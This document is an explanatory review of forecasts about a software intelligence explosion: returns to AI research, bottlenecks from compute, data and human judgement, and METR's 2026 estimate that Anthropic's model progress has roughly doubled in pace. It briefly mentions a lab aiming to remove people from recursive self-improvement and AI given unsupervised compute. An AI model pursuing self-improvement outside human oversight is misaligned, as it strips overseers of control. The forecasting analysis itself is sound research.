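|---|---|---|---|---|
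| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and the SAT solver data are especially limited. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year figure for Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much as progress in hardware.

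Epoch AI, which carried out this work, summarises it in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. The summary gives Stockfish more weight than the other four. It also notes that the loop in the Jones model depends on AI systems that take less compute to run, whereas the computer vision figure measures the compute needed to train a system and the reinforcement learning figure measures the data needed. Epoch AI concludes that the returns to software research might be high enough for an explosion, but that the data are not strong evidence for one.

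### From past data to forecasts

Two forecasts start from these estimates and adjust them to fit AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, puts the most weight on the estimate for computer vision, an r of 1.4. It also gives a rough r of 4 for algorithms in general, found by dividing the yearly growth in their median efficiency (28 per cent) by the yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates (about 7 per cent). This calculation uses the same shortcut that failed for Stockfish, and Eth and Davidson call its assumptions questionable.

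They then argue that measures of efficiency miss much of the benefit of better software, because it also makes AI more capable, and they estimate r at about 1 to 4. But past software progress happened while computing power was growing fast. If the stock of chips stopped growing, they think r might be only 0.5 to 2.

Progress could still be fast at first if r were below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but AI software becomes about 30 times better within a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with how fast the best AI systems were already improving at the time.

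A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, sets out its adjustments one at a time:

1. Start with the estimate for computer vision, 1.4.
2. Double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI.
3. Raise it to 4 for improvements that come after the main training run, such as better scaffolds.
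4. Lower it to 3, because experiment compute would stop growing.
5. Lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick off the easy gains at each new scale of hardware.
6. Lower it to 1.2, because returns will probably worsen as software improves.

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the doubling in step 2, and with the other steps kept in proportion, r would fall to about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden chose the factor of 2 as a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. They treat r as equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale. Their "~60%" chance of acceleration is the share of that range above 1, about 58 per cent, so it rests on their judgement about the range rather than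 on observed frequencies.

They then simulated what happens after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They held computing power fixed and drew the other inputs at random, including the initial speed-up from automation, the room left for software to improve, and r. In about 60 per cent of runs, AI made more than three years' worth of progress at the recent pace within one year. In about 20 per cent, it made more than ten years' worth.

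Whether AI makes three years of progress in one year depends less on r than it might seem. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that automation would initially make software progress 8 times faster. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so AI would begin improving at 4 times its recent overall pace. It could then make three years of progress in one year without accelerating, as long as it didn't slow down much. Making ten years of progress in one year usually requires returns to stay high for a long time. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers.

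### Loops that multiply and add

Both forecasts describe a company in which AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop is while people still do some of the research. Their model links variables to one another, and each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.5 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

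The strengths of different loops add together. The Jones model with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5 has two loops. When A rises by 1 per cent, the amount by which A grows each month rises by 0.5 per cent even if the number of researchers stays the same, and by another 0.6 per cent because the chips can run more AI workers. The total is 1.1, the growth exponent from the previous section. Acceleration sustains itself whenever the total exceeds 1.

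Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition into a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the returns parameter r. The other two numbers measure how much research effort increases as algorithms improve. The simple Jones model leaves them out because it assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort.

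They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure the effect of efficiency on capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has raised the score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in efficiency does the same. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On these assumptions, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

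Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Multiplying 9 per cent by 6.5 gives a loop strength of just under 0.6. Self-sustaining acceleration needs a loop strength of 1, or about 15 per cent a point, which would have taken more than a ninefold gain in productivity.

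Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true strength even lower. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and each point has probably been worth more than the one before. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

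The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for all methods combined. If progress is tenfold and research effort grows as they assumed, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher. The calculation is a sensible way to track the loop over time, but it can't reliably show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

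This estimate is consistent with Forethought's median of 1.2, because a loop can be weak while people still do much of the work and become stronger once AI does all of it.

Other loops could also make up the difference. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. If the loop through algorithms has a strength of 0.6, these economic loops need to add only 0.4 to reach 1. But they are slower, and because they work by increasing chips and data, they can't contribute to an explosion that relies on software alone.

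Acceleration may also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing power for that process to zero, training still needs half as much as before, so efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing code run faster, and less in the search for new designs. AI could therefore become very good at optimising algorithms without improving nearly as fast at the wider range of economically important work.

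### A loop that strengthens and then weakens

The reproduction number in Burtsev's model has a similar threshold, but it makes explicit how the strength of a loop changes as AI improves. It has three parts:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

The gain a is how much more productive research would become if every improvement in AI carried over in full. The closure χ is the fraction of that improvement that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. The hardening σ is how quickly research gets more difficult. Closure differs from autonomy, since a fully automated laboratory can have low closure if most of its results fail their tests, and a laboratory where people review AI's work can have high closure if they do so efficiently.

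In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number starts at 0.75. It rises as closure improves, peaks just under 1.1, and then falls because research gets harder. It is back below 1 well before AI reaches broad human-like competence, which Burtsev places halfway to the limit of current methods. AI still reaches that milestone after 13 years, and superintelligence, which Burtsev places at 80 per cent of the limit, after 25. If AI gave no help with research, reaching them would take 24 and 96 years respectively.

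Feedback can matter even if the reproduction number stays below 1. In a scenario where it never exceeds about 0.2, superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. A new method could also raise the limit and start another round of amplification, so growth might come in several bursts with slower periods between them.

The dates are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the gain, the closure or the hardening. Burtsev chose values for them that would produce different kinds of growth.

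### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has justified the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, in which the general intelligence of AI keeps growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He gives five reasons to doubt that this will happen: such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, physical constraints prevent some kinds of growth, and huge increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in intelligence.

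Thorstad explains why ideas become harder to find by comparing research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first. In drug research, for example, each billion dollars spent led to more than forty new US drug approvals in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that using AIs as researchers wouldn't solve this, because the problems are harder no matter who works on them.

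Every model in this section accepts that point. In the Jones model it is just the assumption that β is above 0. But when AI improves itself, each advance also adds to the research effort, which the pond comparison leaves out. Research productivity can fall steeply even in a field where r is far above 1, as Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows. Thorstad cites a figure from Bloom's team that research productivity fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, so keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort by the end. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-millionfold. That is about 21 doublings of output for about 4 doublings of effort, or an r of about 5. Forethought cites estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware, though it warns that they may be somewhat high.

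Thorstad's point about computing power is harder to answer. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, too, each 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about the same number of points.

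Steady gains on an index could still be enough, because the loop depends on how much each point raises research productivity. If every point multiplies productivity by 1.15, adding points at a steady rate makes productivity grow exponentially. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the size of this multiplier, which Cunningham and colleagues could estimate only roughly. If each point raises productivity very little, Thorstad is right about the loop even if r is well above 1.

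Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's example of Alan Turing because it comes from a single moment at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. A fast start doesn't show that growth will last through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that Chalmers treats intelligence and the ability to design machines as the same thing, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

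The worry about sampling a single moment also applies to the estimates of r, since each covers one field over a few decades at most. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that is possible. The estimates support at most a period of acceleration of unknown length. They don't support growth through many orders of magnitude, so they don't undermine Thorstad's case against the strong claim. That case doesn't rule out a shorter burst that takes AI well past human researchers, and Thorstad says that weaker economic claims about AI and growth deserve serious consideration. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophical critics, similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

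### Better evidence

A more basic weakness of the estimates of r is that economists have to guess what counts as research effort. Counting authors in computer vision leaves out the people in other fields whose ideas it borrowed. Bloom's team measured research effort in the US economy by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, but a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of effort explained progress better than assuming that effort had no effect. They conclude that better statistics can't solve the problem.

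Computing power grew alongside the number of researchers and may explain much of what they achieved. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four AI companies to test how far research labour can replace computing power, but the two versions of its model produced conflicting results.

An experiment could separate these effects. Cunningham and colleagues propose that an AI company randomly assign different amounts of labour and experiment compute to its research teams and compare the teams' progress. That would be expensive, so they also suggest cheaper versions. The company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of moving people, or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The survey would be easy to run, but people are often poor judges of their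 own productivity, which is also a weakness of the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported.

Another experiment could directly measure the weakest number in their calculation, which is how much an extra point of capability adds to researchers' output. A company would give a more capable model to some of its researchers, chosen at random, and measure how much more they achieve than colleagues who kept the old one.

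Companies could also publish figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. They ask, too, for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training. Some new algorithms help only in very large training runs, and a company with a fixed stock of chips might not be able to use them.

Burtsev suggests measuring whether each gain in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next one. This might reveal a strengthening feedback loop before progress visibly speeds up. A company would have to repeat the measurement with each new generation of models.

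## Whether computing power, data and time hold progress back

Besides workers, research needs data, waiting time and compute for experiments, and a laboratory doesn't get more of these by adding AI workers. If one of them runs short, a laboratory could have a million AI workers and still progress slowly. The estimates of r leave out this limit because they treat research effort as a single quantity that AI can supply.

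Suppose 30 per cent of a research project's time is spent on waiting that AI can't shorten. If AI does the other 70 per cent ten times as fast, the project takes 37 per cent as long as before, so research goes 2.7 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 30 per cent, so the speed-up can't exceed about 3.3-fold. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law.

Suppose instead that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times the pace. That is close to the cap in the waiting example, but here the pace has no cap. A hundred times the labour gives 12.6 times the pace, and a thousand times gives 45.

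Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output. The table shows how many times faster research goes when labour grows but compute doesn't, with the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

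| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 45 | None |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35 | 318 | None |

The waiting example uses the same formula as the row for 0.5, with a weight of 30 per cent for waiting instead of 45 per cent for compute.

A limit on the speed-up isn't a ceiling on capability, since research that goes 2.2 times as fast can still go on for ever. It does matter for acceleration. Whitfill and Wu worked out when AI that can replace human researchers would cause explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips. In the notation of the Jones model, their conditions are:

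- With an elasticity above 1, λ must exceed β, as in the simple model.
- With an elasticity of exactly 1, λ times the weight on labour must exceed β. If that weight is 0.55, r has to be above about 1.8.
- With an elasticity below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed number of human researchers set off an explosion without AI. Forethought's median r of 1.2 would meet the first condition but not the other two, although Forethought had already lowered that figure somewhat to allow for fixed compute.

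### The evidence from four laboratories

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company minimises the cost of its research, and so uses more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff. The size of that shift shows how well one can replace the other. Over the period, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even faster. The resulting elasticity of 2.58 suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

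Whitfill and Wu's other version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. As models grow, a test at nearly the size of the newest model takes more chips, so they divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet spending on experiments grew relative to spending on staff, as happens when companies can't replace an input. Their estimate of how easily researchers can substitute for experiments was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

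The two versions disagree because computing power became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The raw compute version has better data. But adding training compute to the calculation reversed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were complete.

The data are also too weak to settle the matter. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version with experiments, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Being wrong by the same factor throughout wouldn't affect the result, but an error that changed over time could badly distort it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took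 only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would make research compute about nine times training compute.

One check in the paper is more damaging than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate for raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below 1, where compute becomes a bottleneck, though they call the results qualitatively similar. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could also be exactly 1.

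### Experiments that need the full scale

If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, a fixed stock of chips may be enough to sustain progress. Forethought points out that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency halves the computing power needed for the experiments that matter. The same chips then support twice as many experiments and twice as many AI workers. Because both inputs grow together, the elasticity of substitution between them no longer matters.

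This reply fails if the experiments that matter must always be run at the scale of the newest model. In that case, better algorithms make the newest model more capable, but testing the next idea at full scale still takes as many chips as before.

Extrapolation could help even then. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A laboratory that could always do this could run a thousand small experiments with the computing power needed for one large one. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed factor, however large, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To sustain acceleration, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, from a thousandth of full scale to a ten-thousandth and so on. Several of Forethought's other suggestions also offer limited gains, such as stopping an experiment once the result is clear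 and removing bugs before it starts, which gains nothing more once all the bugs are gone.

Some algorithms may also be useful only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With training compute at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to a million has no effect unless training compute also increases.

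Algorithms have improved faster at large scales than at small ones, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers expected more chips every year and so developed algorithms for large scales. If the supply stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit the chips they have. They could also work on scaffolds and prompts, which need few large experiments. Nobody knows how much progress this would bring, so a need for full-scale experiments remains the most plausible reason fixed compute could stop a software-only acceleration altogether.

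### The time it takes to train a new model

Training a leading model can take months in a large data centre. If each generation of AI can build a successor only somewhat better than itself, and each successor takes that long to train, training time limits how fast AI can improve.

Forethought replies that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If a run takes two months and algorithms then become 30 times more efficient, the company could make the next run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. If every generation divided its gain the same way, the runs would last 60, 20, 6.7 and 2.2 days and so on, for a total of no more than 90 days.

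That total leaves out the research needed for each thirtyfold gain. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent progress, the first gain takes about three years. The company also can't use the same gain for both speed and capability. And if the runs have a minimum length, so does the generation time, which rules out singular growth but still allows very fast growth.

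Companies can also improve a system between long training runs by giving it a better scaffold or a short round of further training. Cunningham and colleagues mention that future systems might update their own weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) while in use, which would let them learn something new without waiting for the next run. Forethought concludes that retraining would probably delay a software explosion but not prevent it. That seems right as long as efficiency keeps rising, because the length of a run is partly a business decision, and a company that expects its model to be out of date within weeks has good reason to train for only days.

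### Data where nobody can check the answer

A computer can check a proof or run a program against a set of tests. In such fields, AI can produce its own practice problems and learn from the results, so the supply of data depends mainly on computing power. A legal strategy, a novel or a plan for a research programme is much harder to assess. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* applies this point to the whole self-improvement loop, arguing that current systems are especially strong where feedback is plentiful and easy to read, and may be much weaker at creating new abstractions. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that a shortage of data could hold back AI systems that build their own successors, and adds that this might be a good thing.

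A shortage of data would matter more if much of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most of it did. Some of that progress came from filtering the text used early in training, which looks like a one-time gain.

The best reply is that AI can help make the data. Much of a model's later training takes place in practice environments, where it attempts tasks and gets a score. Companies are only beginning to learn how to build good environments, and AI could design more of them. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work by Anson Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have. On that view, data won't become a bottleneck.

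These replies are weaker in fields where results come slowly from the real world. An AI system can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but it still has to wait for clinical trials to show which ones work. A shortage of data could therefore stop AI's progress from accelerating in medicine or management while it kept accelerating in mathematics and programming.

AI research itself falls somewhere between these fields. A computer can measure how well a model predicts text, but in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert says there has long been a gap between that measure and how useful people find the model. AI agents can already lower a model's prediction error without much supervision, but Lambert doubts that agents which do well on a single measure will be able to balance many at once, as the best researchers do. If Lambert is right, AI self-improvement runs short of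 data, as do the fields that could benefit from it.

### Chips, power and money

In a software-only explosion the number of chips stays fixed by definition, so a shortage of new chips can't stop it directly. In practice, the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The compute used to train notable models has grown faster, four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but it can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely.

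Electricity, capital and local opposition could all slow the supply of computing power. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States. Cancelled projects totalled $85 billion over three years. Companies also have to guess future demand before they buy computing power. Technologik quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company would go bankrupt if it bought a trillion dollars' worth of compute a year for 2027 and demand then arrived a year late, or grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

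Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But AI workers and experiments compete for the same chips. If the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and all the labour comes from AI, a company would make the fastest progress by running AI workers on 55 per cent of its research chips and experiments on the other 45 per cent.

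How much a chip shortage matters depends on the strength of the loop through algorithms. If that loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration without new hardware, a shortage only slows progress. If its strength is about 0.6, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated, acceleration also requires the loop in which AI earns money to buy more chips, so cancelled data centres and cautious investors could stop the acceleration.

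### Human judgement

Lambert thinks the final bottlenecks will be the time experiments take and the intuition of the best few researchers. A researcher who works with three or four AI agents gains a lot, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. The agents are also very similar, so they tend to come up with the same solutions. In the Jones model, this duplication means a low λ, which would also lower r.

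People also decide who gets the chips. Lambert regards this as a minor drag on progress, but it makes a company unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power to use without supervision.

Technologik points out that when AI does 95 per cent of a process, the other 5 per cent can determine how fast the whole process runs, whether it consists of taste, creativity or bureaucracy. If that 5 per cent is a share of the original working time, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at 20-fold. If AI takes over more of the work and the human share falls to 1 per cent, the cap rises to 100-fold, so automating the last few tasks raises the cap more than automating all the earlier ones did. Human judgement stops acceleration only if some of the work stays with people permanently, either because AI can't do it or because people won't hand it over.

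There is some evidence that AI is getting better at research taste too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, in which its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. A model can win most such comparisons without being able to choose the direction of a whole research programme, the skill Lambert has in mind. Still, research taste looks like something AI could learn.

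Lambert and Technologik both expect AI to be very good at improving existing methods but are less sure that it will invent the next kind of method. Technologik still expects AI to contribute to new approaches within a decade, at first through researchers and agents working together. It also warns that getting around a bottleneck takes time. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies avoided the costs of Western research by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture drugs, but this took years of trials and negotiation with regulators.

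### The gradualist forecast

Lambert concludes from these frictions that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, even though AI will become central to AI development. But frictions make exponential growth linear only if the losses they cause grow along with capability. If every loop wasted half of its gain, that would halve the constant k in the growth equation and leave the growth exponent unchanged. An exponential process would take twice as long to double, but it would still be exponential.

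Lambert expects the losses to grow. He writes that more agents and more compute bring more repetition, and he borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. But Lambert doesn't measure how fast the losses grow, so his forecast of linear progress is a judgement from experience. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the measure, since steady gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index would form a straight line even while the efficiency behind them multiplied every year.

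François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made an earlier version of the gradualist case in a 2017 essay. In a later AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, he agreed that systems can improve themselves recursively. He said this typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation and improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. He gave science as an example of progress that isn't exponential.

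Yudkowsky answered the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He pointed out that programs had recently improved very quickly at Go without anything he would call seed AI. A field can therefore move fast even if self-improvement is weak. This supports his wider view that capability can jump, but it doesn't answer Chollet's point about bottlenecks. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one, whereas few other problems allow so many experiments with such clear results.

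Chollet's argument is strongest when AI can't improve the next bottleneck, such as a fixed number of full-scale experiments, and weaker when it can. He seems to think there is plenty of room for AI to work on new bottlenecks. According to Summify's summary of another interview, his laboratory now gives priority to recursive self-improvement and aims to remove people from the process.

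## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The estimate is also very uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times, and not everyone on its team agreed on 2.

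METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

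### Where the twofold figure comes from

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the possible error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to treat task difficulty. When METR tried other assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

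An index estimates a model's capability from the tasks it solves, so the estimate depends on how hard those tasks are. Suppose a new model raises the score on a test from 90 to 95 per cent. It has improved a little if the newly solved tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, but a lot if they are far harder. Anthropic's models are getting close to full marks on many of its benchmarks, so the index increasingly depends on assumptions about task difficulty. The bottom of the range, 1.1, means hardly any acceleration.

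The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the rise.

Data on unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change of pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the data on public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. METR was able to add models Anthropic had not released, dating each from the day most employees could use it. With those included, a lasting change of pace fits the data better than a single jump.

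Anthropic's estimate is similar. In its August risk report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

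Readers can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made them to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR replied that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The case for a doubling therefore rests partly on an index with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 and partly on the judgement of a team that saw more of the evidence. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions, so it had some reason to say less about them.

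### Dividing the credit between AI and computing power

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the causes multiply, a twofold speed-up would then be a factor of 1.74 from AI times 1.15 from everything else. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

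Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. But that leaves experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once experiment compute is included, AI's share falls below half. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, the formula used in the previous section.
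2. AI makes each researcher K times as productive. Researchers then have K times as many ideas ready to test, so the company has good reason to increase experiment compute K-fold as well.
3. Together, the two increases speed up progress by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. On a logarithmic scale, AI's labour supplies 55 per cent of the gain and the extra compute 45 per cent.
4. METR's 80 per cent therefore splits into 44 per cent for AI and 36 per cent for experiment compute. The other 20 per cent still belongs to other causes.

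The twofold speed-up is the product of three factors, 1.36 × 1.28 × 1.15. Extra experiment compute (1.28) accounts for a little over a third of the speed-up, and AI (1.36) is still the largest single cause.

Step 2 is plausible. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. But the step assumes that Anthropic can keep buying compute at a steady price. If the price of an additional chip doubled every time the company doubled its experiment compute, it would do best to respond to a K-fold gain in productivity by raising compute by a factor of only about K^0.35. AI's share of the total acceleration would then be about 62 per cent.

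The weights in step 1 are uncertain too. A company's spending on staff and compute would give some idea of how much each contributes, but Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Growth in experiment compute would be a more direct test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute. If they did so regularly, outsiders could see whether experiment compute rose as much as Tadepalli expects.

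METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because there are two ways to divide the credit. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, then AI contributed to the gain from compute as well as the gain from its own labour, which supports a figure near 80 per cent. In an intelligence explosion that relies on software alone, the supply of chips is fixed, so only the gain from AI's labour counts. Tadepalli calculates that gain as a factor of 1.36.

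### What lines of code measure

Anthropic's coding figures suggest a much larger change. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

The share of code that AI writes, which is over 80 per cent at Anthropic, is an even poorer guide to how much AI speeds up research. It can't go above 100 per cent, however fast research becomes. It would also be the same whether AI finished a day's programming in an hour and the code worked, or researchers had to spend the rest of the day correcting it.

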